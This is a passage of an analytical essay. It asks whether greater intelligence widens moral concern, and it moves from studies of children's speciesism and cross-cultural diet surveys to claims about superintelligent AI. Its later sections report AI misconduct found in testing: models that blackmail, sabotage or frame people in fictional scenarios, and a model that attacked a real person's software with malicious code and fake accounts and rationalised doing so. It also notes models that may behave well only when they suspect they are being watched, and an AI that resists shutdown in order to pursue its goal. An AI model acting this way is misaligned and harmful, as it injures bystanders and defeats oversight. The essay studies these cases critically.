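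A child who answers at random looks perfectly impartial by this method, because random answers produce a lead of zero. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension question twice, and the remaining children's answers did change with the story. Spanish children favoured a smart human over a less smart monkey by 27 points, but favoured the monkey by 45 points when it was cleverer than any person. But when one smart person was on one boat and five less smart people were on the other, Spanish adults favoured the five by 53 points and children by only 17. Some of the children may therefore have been guessing, which would make them look less speciesist than they are. Spanish children and adults didn't differ significantly when the choice was between one human and five monkeys.

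But random answers can't explain why most American children chose to save 100 dogs over one person. Paruzel-Czachura (2024) also found the same difference between children and adults in Poland.

### Caring about different things with age

In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018) had 151 children aged four to ten at a science museum place 24 pictures on a mat with three rings, for things they cared about a lot, a little or not at all. The pictures included family members, foreigners, villains, animals, plants and objects. Unlike people given sinking-boat dilemmas, the children did not have to choose between them and could care about everything.

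The children's overall level of concern didn't change measurably with age. Older children left fewer things out, but they also put fewer in the centre and more in the middle ring. They cared more than younger children about sick children, people in wheelchairs and trees, and less about cats. The gap between humans and other living things also grew, from 0.20 to 0.57 on a log-odds scale.

Afterwards each child received six stickers and could give some to children who might not get any. Older children gave more (a correlation of 0.45 with age). Among children of the same age, those who cared more about humans gave slightly more (0.17), but concern for animals and plants was essentially unrelated to giving (0.02). So the older children were more generous to other children, but they also showed a wider gap between their concern for humans and their concern for animals.

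### Reasons for eating animals

Older people also have more arguments for eating meat. In *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*, McGuire, Bagus and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United Kingdom how acceptable it is to eat animals, and why.

| Group | Okay | A bit okay or a bit not okay | Not okay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 children aged 9 to 11 | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| 76 adolescents aged 12 to 17 | 70% | 24% | 7% |
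| 113 adults | 56% | 27% | 18% |

Relative to how often they mentioned animal welfare, adults were more likely than children to say that eating meat is natural, necessary or normal, or that humane slaughter makes it acceptable, but no more likely to say that meat tastes nice. McGuire and colleagues suggest that people need such arguments once they know how farms produce meat, because they care about animals but still eat them. Many children don't know enough about how meat is produced to feel this conflict.

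This looks like Haidt's picture of moral reasoning, in which people decide first and find reasons later. But it doesn't take much intelligence to say that eating meat is natural, since a teenager can learn that argument from a relative.

The same study seems to contradict the sinking-boat results, because adults scored no higher than children on the Speciesism Scale, and adolescents scored highest of all. But judging from the reported statistics, this comparison included only 202 people, of whom only about 13 were children. The true average for adults could be anywhere from 0.4 points below the children's to 0.7 points above it on the seven-point scale. McGuire and colleagues also cite an earlier British study in which children of the same age scored lower than adults.

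The apparent softening between adolescence and adulthood is also doubtful, because the researchers recruited the adolescents in schools and the adults online. Sixteen per cent of the adults were vegetarian or vegan, compared with about 7 per cent of British adults generally.

### Age brings more than ability

Adults reason better than children and save fewer dogs from the sinking boats, but they have also spent more years among people who eat animals and learned what those people think about it. The difference in their choices therefore doesn't show that intelligence narrows moral concern.

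```
Ability:        age  --->  better reasoning        --->  concern for animals
Socialization:  age  --->  exposure to adult norms --->  concern for animals
```

The share of people who chose to save one human over one dog was 50 percentage points higher among adults than among children. We can't work out the separate effects of reasoning and socialization from this difference alone. Better reasoning may have had no effect, in which case socialization produced all 50 points. Reasoning could also have lowered the share by 10 points while socialization raised it by 60, or both could have raised it.

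Test-makers set IQ scores relative to people of the same age, so the comparison also isn't about IQ in the usual sense. A typical nine-year-old and a typical forty-year-old both have an IQ of 100, although the adult can solve harder problems.

Comparing children of different ages gives a better clue. Reasoning improves a great deal between the ages of five and nine, so if better reasoning by itself made people put humans first, we'd expect a clear trend across those years. But in Wilks and Caviola's main study, age in that range correlated with favouring humans over dogs at only 0.12, and over pigs at 0.04, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Wilks and Caviola think the change comes later, probably in adolescence, as children learn how adults use animals. Generation may also matter, since older adults, who grew up when fewer people talked about animal rights, favoured humans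 over dogs slightly more than younger adults did.

This doesn't rule out Singer's escalator. Better reasoning may still lead people towards wider concern, but if so, something else about growing up in these countries has a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

The same objection applies to results that favour intelligence. Older children gave away more stickers, which may reflect better reasoning, but adults had also spent more years telling them to share. British children with high IQs were more likely to become vegetarian, but they also tended to stay in education longer and so met different people. A fairer test would compare whether nine-year-olds of different ability, but with similar homes and schools, choose to save the dog.

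### The people psychologists usually study

Differences between countries can mislead researchers in much the same way as differences in age, because the norms people absorb also depend on where they live. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) coined the term WEIRD for the people psychologists usually study. It cites an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96 per cent of participants came from Western industrialized countries, which have 12 per cent of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

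Henrich and colleagues accept that researchers can generalize from a narrow sample when people vary little from one society to another, or when the sample is near the middle of the human range. Examining a few Canadians, for example, would be enough to find out how many chambers the human heart has. But they found that WEIRD people often differ from others in fairness, cooperation and moral reasoning, and are often at the extreme. Societies even differ in how strongly people experience a visual illusion in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal.

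Henrich and colleagues focused on things that researchers had assumed to be universal, such as eyesight, and left out personal values because people already expect those to vary. Attitudes to animals are more like values, so there is even less reason to assume that Western results about them hold elsewhere.

The correlation between intelligence and an attitude can change sign from one country to another, which matters more here than differences in average attitudes. Suppose 60 per cent of high scorers and 40 per cent of low scorers adopt whichever diet the educated people around them admire, and the rest do the opposite. In a country where educated people admire vegetarianism, 60 per cent of high scorers and 40 per cent of low scorers will be vegetarian. If there are equal numbers of high and low scorers, the correlation is 0.2. In a country where educated people admire eating meat, the percentages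 swap and the correlation is -0.2. In both countries intelligence helps people absorb local norms, as it may have done among the Minnesota students.

### Vegetarianism in India

India shows how much diet can depend on local norms. In Pew Research Center's *Religion and food* (2021), 39 per cent of Indian adults called themselves vegetarian, compared with 4.5 per cent of the 1970 British cohort. Interviewers questioned 29,999 people face to face in 17 languages, according to the Indian online magazine IDR.

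Among Jains, 92 per cent were vegetarian, compared with 59 per cent of Sikhs, 44 per cent of Hindus and 8 per cent of Muslims. The share of Hindus who were vegetarian ranged from 71 per cent in the north to 18 per cent in the east. Hindus who said religion was very important to them were more often vegetarian than other Hindus (46 against 33 per cent), and those from lower castes were less often vegetarian than those from the general category (40 against 53 per cent). Vegetarianism is therefore a poor measure of how far people have followed Singer's argument, since northern Hindus are unlikely to have followed it four times as often as eastern ones.

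*‘Provincialising’ Vegetarianism* (Natrajan and Jacob, 2018) uses older and more detailed surveys. In one, 66 per cent of Brahmins, traditionally the highest-ranking caste, were vegetarian, compared with 13 per cent of people in the Scheduled Castes, groups once treated as untouchable. In another, vegetarianism rose from 25 per cent in the poorest fifth of the population to 40 per cent in the richest.

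These figures are enough to produce a link between vegetarianism and intelligence scores even if intelligence has no effect on diet. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 Brahmins score high on a test, compared with 400 of 1,000 people from the Scheduled Castes, because the Brahmins had better schooling. Suppose also that within each group, high and low scorers are equally likely to be vegetarian.

| | High scorers who are vegetarian | Low scorers who are vegetarian |
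|---|---|---|
| Brahmins | 396 of 600 (66%) | 264 of 400 (66%) |
| Scheduled Castes | 52 of 400 (13%) | 78 of 600 (13%) |
| Both | 448 of 1,000 (45%) | 342 of 1,000 (34%) |

A researcher who ignored caste would find that high scorers were clearly more often vegetarian. But some Indians now see eating meat as a sign of progress and status. If high scorers in some places were the first to adopt this view, they would eat more meat than low scorers of the same caste.

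Indians also have reasons to misreport what they eat. Natrajan and Jacob note that people may hide meat-eating from an interviewer, and that mobs have attacked people accused of eating beef. Their comparison of survey answers with production figures implies that Indians eat 1.4 times as much chicken as they report, and 2.7 times as much beef. They conclude that the true share of vegetarians is probably nearer 20 per cent than the 23 to 37 per cent that the older surveys suggest. If high scorers are better at spotting the respectable answer, they may exaggerate their vegetarianism more than others do.

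Even when people report their diet honestly, being vegetarian means something different in India than in North America. *Compassion and contamination. Cultural differences in vegetarianism* (Ruby, Heine and colleagues, 2013) compared vegetarians with meat-eaters in both places. White American vegetarians were more concerned about animal welfare than meat-eaters were, but among Indians the difference wasn't significant, according to the abstract on the food-research site TABLE. Indian vegetarians believed more strongly than Indian meat-eaters that meat pollutes the person who eats it, and they put more weight on purity, authority and loyalty to the group.

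Ruby and colleagues attribute the contrast to how people become vegetarian. Most Western vegetarians chose to give up meat, whereas vegetarianism in India "is associated with tradition, power and status", according to a passage quoted in Pacific Standard's *What Does Being a Vegetarian Say About You?*. In Minnesota, bright students moved away from tradition and authority. If bright Indian students do the same, some may begin eating meat, but that wouldn't mean they care less about animals.

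### Moral circles in 36 countries

A questionnaire about moral concern avoids some of the problems with using diet to measure it. *Moral expansiveness around the world* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2023) reports results from 6,665 people recruited through universities in 36 countries, including Nigeria, Pakistan, China and Peru. Participants placed 30 beings and things, from relatives to villains, animals and plants, in rings that showed how much moral concern they had for each. The average total score was 46 out of 90.

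Only about 4 per cent of the variation in scores was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. A country's wealth, prosperity and level of democracy had no measurable link with its average score, so there's little sign here that people in rich democracies have wider moral circles than everyone else. But students from different countries may be more alike than the general populations of those countries, which would make the countries look more similar than they are.

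The total is also a weak measure of concern for animals. Someone who gives full concern to every human except the villains, and none to any animal or plant, scores 45, almost exactly the average.

Within countries, people who saw a wider gap between rich and poor than their compatriots did had slightly smaller moral circles (a coefficient of -0.53, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from -0.86 to -0.20). But in countries where people on average saw a wider gap, average moral circles were slightly larger (0.78, from -0.09 to 1.64), though that could be due to chance. Someone who had only the country averages might therefore have got the direction of the relationship among individuals wrong.

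The same mistake is possible with intelligence. In this invented example, each country has two people.

| | Lower scorer | Higher scorer | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | IQ 85, moral circle 44 | IQ 95, moral circle 40 | IQ 90, moral circle 42 |
| Country B | IQ 95, moral circle 50 | IQ 105, moral circle 46 | IQ 100, moral circle 48 |

Suppose Country B has a higher average IQ and a larger average moral circle than Country A, but within each country, people with higher IQs have smaller circles. People in Country B may have larger circles for a reason unrelated to IQ, such as greater trust in strangers. In Kirkland and colleagues' data, people who were more trusting than others in their own country also had larger moral circles.

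The argument from the Flynn effect has the same weakness, with generations in place of countries.

Kirkland and colleagues didn't measure intelligence, and neither did the Indian surveys. The studies described earlier that compared ability with diet or concern for animals all took place in Europe or the United States, so they can't show whether the link is positive, negative or absent elsewhere. India would be a good place to find out. Researchers could give adults an ability test and the Speciesism Scale, then compare people of the same caste, religion and region. If Singer is right, people who score higher on the ability test should be less speciesist both in Haryana, where over three quarters of people reported eating no meat, fish or eggs in the month before one survey, and in Kerala, where fewer than 5 per cent did. If the result differed between the two states, local norms would be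 a better explanation.

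## From human correlations to more capable minds

Even if researchers ran that study in India and found that high scorers were less speciesist in Haryana, Kerala and everywhere else they looked, every participant would still be human. Yet some people use evidence about humans to predict the behaviour of superintelligent AI, a machine far more capable than any person at almost every mental task. They argue that cleverer people are kinder to weaker beings, so a superintelligent machine should be kinder still. Humans would then be the weaker beings, so it matters a lot whether the argument is right.

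The essay *Solace* starts from people with IQs of 160 or more and cites the psychologist Linda Silverman, who describes gifted children defending classmates from teasing, worrying about world hunger and rescuing injured animals. The essay *golden rule and agi* cites studies linking intelligence to altruism, adds that other intelligent species show empathy, and suggests that smarter beings may all discover that cooperation is the best policy. A forum post, *a quick thought about AI alignment*, argues that if intelligence led humans to extend compassion to other creatures, a machine with more intelligence and no animal instincts might go further. The post calls this "by no means a strong argument".

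Silverman's examples don't show how many children with average scores also rescue animals. In the sinking-boat study, which didn't select children for intelligence, most of the American children chose to save 100 dogs over one person. The species people usually mention here, such as elephants and dolphins, live in groups, so group life may matter more than intelligence. Octopuses solve puzzles but live mostly alone and sometimes eat each other. Cooperation benefits a selfish player only when the others can punish cheating, and humans might be unable to punish a superintelligence.

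### Why the argument comes naturally

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, tested whether people assume that more intelligent machines are more moral. They ran nine studies with 3,895 people in total and registered their plans in advance.

In one study, 362 British participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, and then about a breakthrough that raised the character's intelligence from very low to superhuman. The text defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they might be. Even so, participants rated Tom's moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair) 0.84 points higher after the breakthrough on a seven-point scale, and OmegaAI's 1.75 points higher. Trust in OmegaAI rose by about two points, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

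Participants expected Tom's and OmegaAI's understanding of moral norms to rise even more, by about 2.5 points. That is reasonable, since understanding a norm takes some intelligence. The low starting point may also explain part of the rise in motivation, because a machine that doesn't know what harm is can hardly try to avoid it.

But people also made the inference in the other direction. In another of the studies, participants who read that Tom had become much more moral rated him 0.55 points more intelligent, while those who read that he had become much more intelligent rated him only 0.22 points more moral. There is no reason to expect a treatment that makes someone kinder to improve his arithmetic, so this looks like a halo effect, in which one good quality makes people assume others.

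The expectations could still be right. The results only suggest that we should give little weight to how plausible the argument feels. In the last study, participants expected a smarter AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

### Beyond the human range

Most of the human data come from people with IQs between 70 and 130. Scores stop being meaningful not far above that range, because IQ compares people with one another. A score of 200 is 6.7 standard deviations above the mean, which about one person in 76 billion should reach, so it has no clear meaning in a population of eight billion. A machine can be better than any human at mathematics or planning, but there is no agreed way to convert its lead into IQ points.

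Suppose, all the same, that a mind could have an IQ of 250, ten standard deviations above average, and that the British link between childhood IQ and readiness to give up meat continued in a straight line. With a correlation of 0.15, the mind's expected readiness would be 1.5 standard deviations above the human average. The vegetarians were the readiest 4.5 per cent of the cohort, so their readiness was at least 1.7 standard deviations above average. Minds with the same IQ would still vary in readiness, so about 42 per cent of those at 250 would reach that level and give up meat. Even on these generous assumptions, a mind cleverer than anyone who has ever lived would probably keep eating meat.

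Some links are stronger, such as the one between intelligence and racism among British women born in 1970, and extrapolating from them would give a bigger change. But there is no good reason to trust a straight-line extrapolation. The table shows three hypothetical relationships between IQ and moral concern, in standard deviations from the human average.

| IQ | Straight line | Levels off | Turns down |
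|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | -0.15 | -0.16 | -0.19 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 115 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 130 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 250 | 1.50 | 0.50 | -0.30 |

Distinguishing 0.30 from 0.26 would take about 4,900 people with an IQ of 130, and the study of gifted German adults had far fewer. So we can't tell from the human data which column is right, and the columns give completely different predictions for the more capable minds we care about.

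The correlation between intelligence and moral concern might well change beyond the human range. Even the most intelligent human depends on other people and can be hurt by them, which is one of the ordinary reasons for being considerate. Someone who needed and feared nobody would lack that reason, and no human sample includes such a person.

An average tendency is also less reassuring about machines than about people. If most clever people are kind, they can restrain the few who aren't. Companies run many copies of the same AI model, and if that model has bad values, so do all its copies.

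### Minds with a different history

People of every IQ descend from social animals, start life helpless, and grow up with adults teaching them to share. Intelligence may widen moral concern only by acting on the dispositions this shared history produced.

For example, suppose that concern equals sympathy multiplied by understanding. If someone with a sympathy of 5 increases her understanding from 1 to 2, her concern rises from 5 to 10. A mind with no sympathy has a concern of 0 at either level of understanding. Researchers who studied only humans would rarely meet anyone with no sympathy, so they would conclude, correctly for humans, that understanding widens concern.

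People with psychopathy come closest to the second case. Myers and Everett cite research suggesting that such people can be highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well without feeling much motivation to follow them.

*Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, makes a similar point about reflection. It accepts that some people become kinder as they learn and think, but calls this "a contingent fact about us". Someone who reflects on her selfishness may try to change because she already wants to be a better person. A machine that examined its goals would judge them by what it wanted to want, which might have nothing to do with kindness.

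Another essay, *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, argues that even humans expanded their moral circles largely because they weighed the advantages and disadvantages, rather than mainly on principle. It suggests comparing how humans treat cats and chickens. We are far more intelligent than both, yet we pamper cats and farm chickens, so our intelligence can't explain the difference.

Today's AI models are less alien than this suggests, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. That writing contains most published moral arguments, including Singer's. A model could pick up human sympathy from it, or something that works like sympathy. But people have also written propaganda, manuals for torturers and many stories about murderous robots, so it isn't obvious in advance what a model will learn from the mixture.

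### If reason alone could motivate

Some philosophers would reply that a mind's history doesn't matter, because morality applies to anything that can reason. Socrates held that virtue is a form of knowledge and that nobody does wrong knowingly. On his view, a thief has made a mistake about what is good. Immanuel Kant based moral agency on rationality. He asked whether a person could want everyone to act on her principle, and argued that someone who makes false promises can't, because if everyone made them, nobody would believe a promise.

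Modern moral realists hold that moral facts exist independently of anyone's attitudes. If so, a more intelligent mind should be better at finding them, as it would be at finding facts about chemistry. Some realists, including Russ Shafer-Landau, add that moral reasons are intrinsically motivating to any rational agent. If both claims are true, a superintelligence could discover that cruelty is wrong and would then have some motivation to avoid it.

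The philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show that an agent must respect others in order to be consistent:

1. Anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and a basic level of well-being in order to act.
2. She must therefore claim a right to them.
3. Her only ground for the claim is that she is an agent with purposes.
4. Other agents have the same ground, so she must grant them the same right.

Waser drew on this principle in 2008 to argue that AI systems would converge on certain moral systems under only mild constraints. The weak step in the argument is from needing something to claiming that others owe it to you. A chess player needs her queen, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty to spare it. A machine could likewise need its freedom, and fight for it, without claiming that anyone owes it anything.

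Many moral realists also think that we can discover moral facts but deny that discovering them guarantees acting on them. And those facts might conflict with what humans want. A machine that gave equal weight to similar pains might put the suffering of chickens ahead of the interests of the people who eat them.

Psychologists have found only weak links between intelligence and moral attitudes, and these links depend on the topic. This fits poorly with the idea that intelligence reveals moral truth and that knowing the truth changes behaviour. A moral realist can answer that greed and habit get in the way in humans, and that a machine might have neither. That is a fair reply, but a machine without human instincts might also lack the good ones, such as the instinct to comfort a crying child.

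### What the orthogonality thesis does and doesn't rule out

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the opposite view in 2012 and called it the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Myers and Everett quote Stuart Armstrong's version of the thesis: "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Armstrong excludes goals too complex to be feasible and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid.

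Bostrom's example is an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. Greater intelligence would help it build better factories. It might take people apart for raw materials, without any hostility, because its goal gives it no reason to spare them. It would also try to gain money and power and avoid being switched off, since these help with almost any goal.

The argument for the thesis comes from Hume, who held that reason alone can't give anyone new wants. If Shafer-Landau is right that moral reasons motivate every rational agent, this argument fails, at least for agents able to grasp those reasons. Philosophers haven't settled which view is right.

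The thesis is about which minds are possible, so a correlation, which only shows which minds are common, doesn't refute it. Big pianos are more often black than small ones, but a piano of any size can be painted pink. Similarly, intelligent minds could usually be kind because of how evolution or engineers made them, even if almost any goal is possible.

So a correlation in humans, however strong, wouldn't refute the thesis. One highly intelligent person who doesn't care about others is enough to show that intelligence and indifference can go together, and there have probably been many such people. The thesis also doesn't show that a superintelligence would be cruel, because kindness is one of the goals it could have. To predict a machine's goals, we need to know how people made it.

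### How far the human data should move us

Even if human studies can't settle the question, they might be some evidence that intelligence produces moral concern in minds generally. We can use Bayes' theorem to work out how strong that evidence is. Suppose the only two possibilities are that intelligence generally produces moral concern, in any sort of mind, and that the link is specific to human culture. Someone starts out giving the first possibility a 30 per cent chance.

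Suppose also that the human data we have were 80 per cent likely if the general explanation is true and 60 per cent likely if the cultural one is. The second figure is high because clever people who absorb the views of educated Westerners would give much the same answers. Then:

updated probability = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 0.36

All those studies have raised the probability of the general explanation from 30 per cent to only about 36 per cent, because the two explanations predict nearly the same thing. The data were 1.3 times as likely under the general explanation as under the other, and the ratio would have had to exceed 2.3 to raise the probability past 50 per cent.

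More studies of the same kind wouldn't help much. If Western norms produced the first result, they probably produced the others too. Treating five such studies as independent evidence would raise the probability from 30 to 64 per cent, but only by counting the same evidence five times.

A study in a place where educated people admire indifference would be far more useful. Suppose high scorers there have a 70 per cent chance of showing more concern for outsiders if the general explanation is right, and a 10 per cent chance if the cultural one is. Finding that they do would raise the probability of the general explanation from 36 to 80 per cent, and finding that they don't would lower it to 16 per cent. All these inputs are invented, and a reader who thinks the existing data fit the cultural explanation badly should start above 36 per cent.

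### Larger models and human moral judgements

AI systems offer more direct evidence because researchers can compare models of different ability. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 versions of language models, ranging from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Each model decided whom a self-driving car should spare in thousands of unavoidable crashes.

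The crashes varied in nine ways, including whether the victims were young or old, human or pet, and many or few. Takemoto measured how strongly each factor influenced a model's choices and compared the results with 40 million decisions by people around the world. The overall difference is a distance:

D = √(sum of the nine squared differences between model and humans)

If a model differed from people by 0.3 on species and 0.4 on age but matched them on everything else, D would be √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

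Larger models were closer to people. The distance fell by about 21 per cent for every tenfold increase in size, so a model 1,000 times larger would be about half as far away. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among smaller models. Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) had found a weaker correlation with size in an earlier study of openly available models, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, with exceptions within some families of models.

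This is good evidence that larger models match human judgements better, which isn't the same as caring more about the weak. Human players of the crash game strongly favoured people over pets, so a model that gave a dog the same weight as a person would match them less closely and score worse. The American children who hesitated between a human and a dog would also score badly.

On another test, larger models looked less impartial than smaller ones. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) measured support for impartial beneficence, the view that we should help everyone equally, however distant. Most models endorsed it much more strongly than ordinary people do. The smaller models endorsed it most strongly, while the larger ones were closer to ordinary people and so further from Singer's position. Small models might agree with whatever they read, as acquiescent survey participants do, but this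 can't explain the whole pattern, because most models strongly rejected statements in favour of harming some people to help others.

### How models weigh animals' interests

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė et al., 2025) tested models on 1,003 speciesist statements covering 44 kinds of animal. More than half of the statements were about animals that people eat. Models had to classify each statement as speciesist or not and, separately, as morally wrong or not. Leading models usually classified the statements as speciesist but rarely as wrong. Their answers about farm animals reflected much the same views as those of the people whose writing they were trained on.

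Other tests check whether a model shows concern without being asked. MANTA gives the model ordinary requests that involve animals' interests, checks whether it brings those interests up, and then pushes back three times to see whether it keeps its view. But a model can write thoughtfully about bulls and still book tickets to a bullfight, so *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tests models that can act by using tools. For similar reasons, Caviola and colleagues observed what people chose after filling in the Speciesism Scale.

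To find out whether capability affects moral concern, researchers would have to compare more and less capable models that learned from the same text and had the same training afterwards. Otherwise, a high score might only mean that a company had taught its model to mention animal welfare.

### What training changes

Before releasing a language model, companies train it to predict text, then train it further to be helpful, refuse dangerous requests and behave well. Experiments at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, show how much this further training matters (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*).

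They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did something of this kind in 22 per cent of cases. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different material:

| Further training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | 15% |
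| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | 3% |
| Thoughtful advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The copies all started with the same abilities, so differences in intelligence can't explain the results. A model also misbehaved more when the researchers told it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4, was larger than Sonnet 4 but more prone to this misconduct.

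Singer might see support in the third and fourth rows. Explaining why an act was wrong worked much better than showing the model good behaviour, and advice about other people's problems carried over to situations in which the AI itself faced the temptation. But the reasons came from a document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to behave, not from the model's own intelligence. Someone could write equally articulate explanations of why an AI should put its own survival first, and these experiments give no reason to think a clever model would resist them.

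The tests covered a few kinds of misconduct in invented settings. Kutasov and colleagues also say they lack systematic evidence about how well their methods work as models become more capable.

### Attacks that a model judged harmful

A more capable model can know that an act is harmful and do it anyway. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing models' hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real person who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to that person's software project and created fake accounts to push for the code to be accepted. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

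Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They added hints or statements to the model's notes that the target was a real person outside the test. When asked after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was off limits. But it kept attacking in every run, even after 16 additions. When the notes also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

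This is the gap between moral competence and moral motivation that Myers and Everett's participants overlooked. Socrates could reply that the model didn't really know the attack was wrong while it was working. That reply has some support, because in many attacks harm never appeared in the models' reasoning. But if he is right, moral knowledge requires more than the ability to give the right answer, and it's unclear why extra intelligence would provide the rest.

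Mythos 5 also tended to argue that its target was part of the exercise. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the person running the project was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured continuing the attack, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than less capable Claude models. This resembles Haidt's account of people who use their intelligence to justify what they were going to do anyway.

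The researchers then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Company | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
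| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

In some model families the rate rose with capability, from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Part of the reason is that weaker models ran into practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so its rate of 0 per cent is not evidence of kindness.

The newer Claude models did much better, but this may not show that progress brings good conduct. They were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour, so they may have been careful only because they thought they were being watched. GPT-6 Astra usually said that its surroundings were fake, which makes its 32 per cent hard to interpret too. These were also all hacking exercises, in which the models' task was to attack something, and the models might behave quite differently in a hospital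 or a school.

### Capability and safety training

Because companies train their models to behave well, comparing strong models with weak ones can give a misleading picture of what capability does. A rich company can afford both a larger model and more safety training:

```
Ability:   larger model  --->  better conduct
Training:  larger model  <---  company's resources  --->  safety training  --->  better conduct
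```

Suppose that 80 of 100 large models have had thorough safety training, compared with 20 of 100 small ones. Whatever their size, 90 per cent of the thoroughly trained models pass a test of good conduct, and 40 per cent of the others pass. Then 80 of the large models pass and only 50 of the small ones, although size has no effect on whether a model passes.

Myers and Everett think this is largely why more capable models match human morality better. They argue that the link would no longer hold if competition led companies to spend less on safety, or if someone released a powerful model without safety training. Takemoto found that larger models came closer to human judgements even after adjusting for model family and release date. But neither family nor release date measures how much safety training a model had, and 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025. He also mostly used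 models that companies had trained to follow instructions, because models without that training often give unreliable answers.

Sometimes companies give a model more safety training because it is more capable and could do more damage. Safety training is then a mediator, since greater capability leads the company to add training, which improves the model's conduct. This doesn't support the argument for benevolent AI, which depends on intelligence itself making a machine kind, without anyone arranging it.

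A more capable model might also learn more thoroughly from its training, much as stronger students in Minnesota may have absorbed more of what their colleges taught. Capable models would then end up kinder than weak ones if their training was good, and worse if it was bad.

Researchers could test whether intelligence itself favours kindness by training small and large models in a sealed environment, with some copies trained to be considerate and others to be callous. Models of both sizes would get identical training. If intelligence favours kindness, the large models should be harder to make callous than the small ones. If it only helps models learn, the large models should learn both considerateness and callousness more thoroughly than the small ones.
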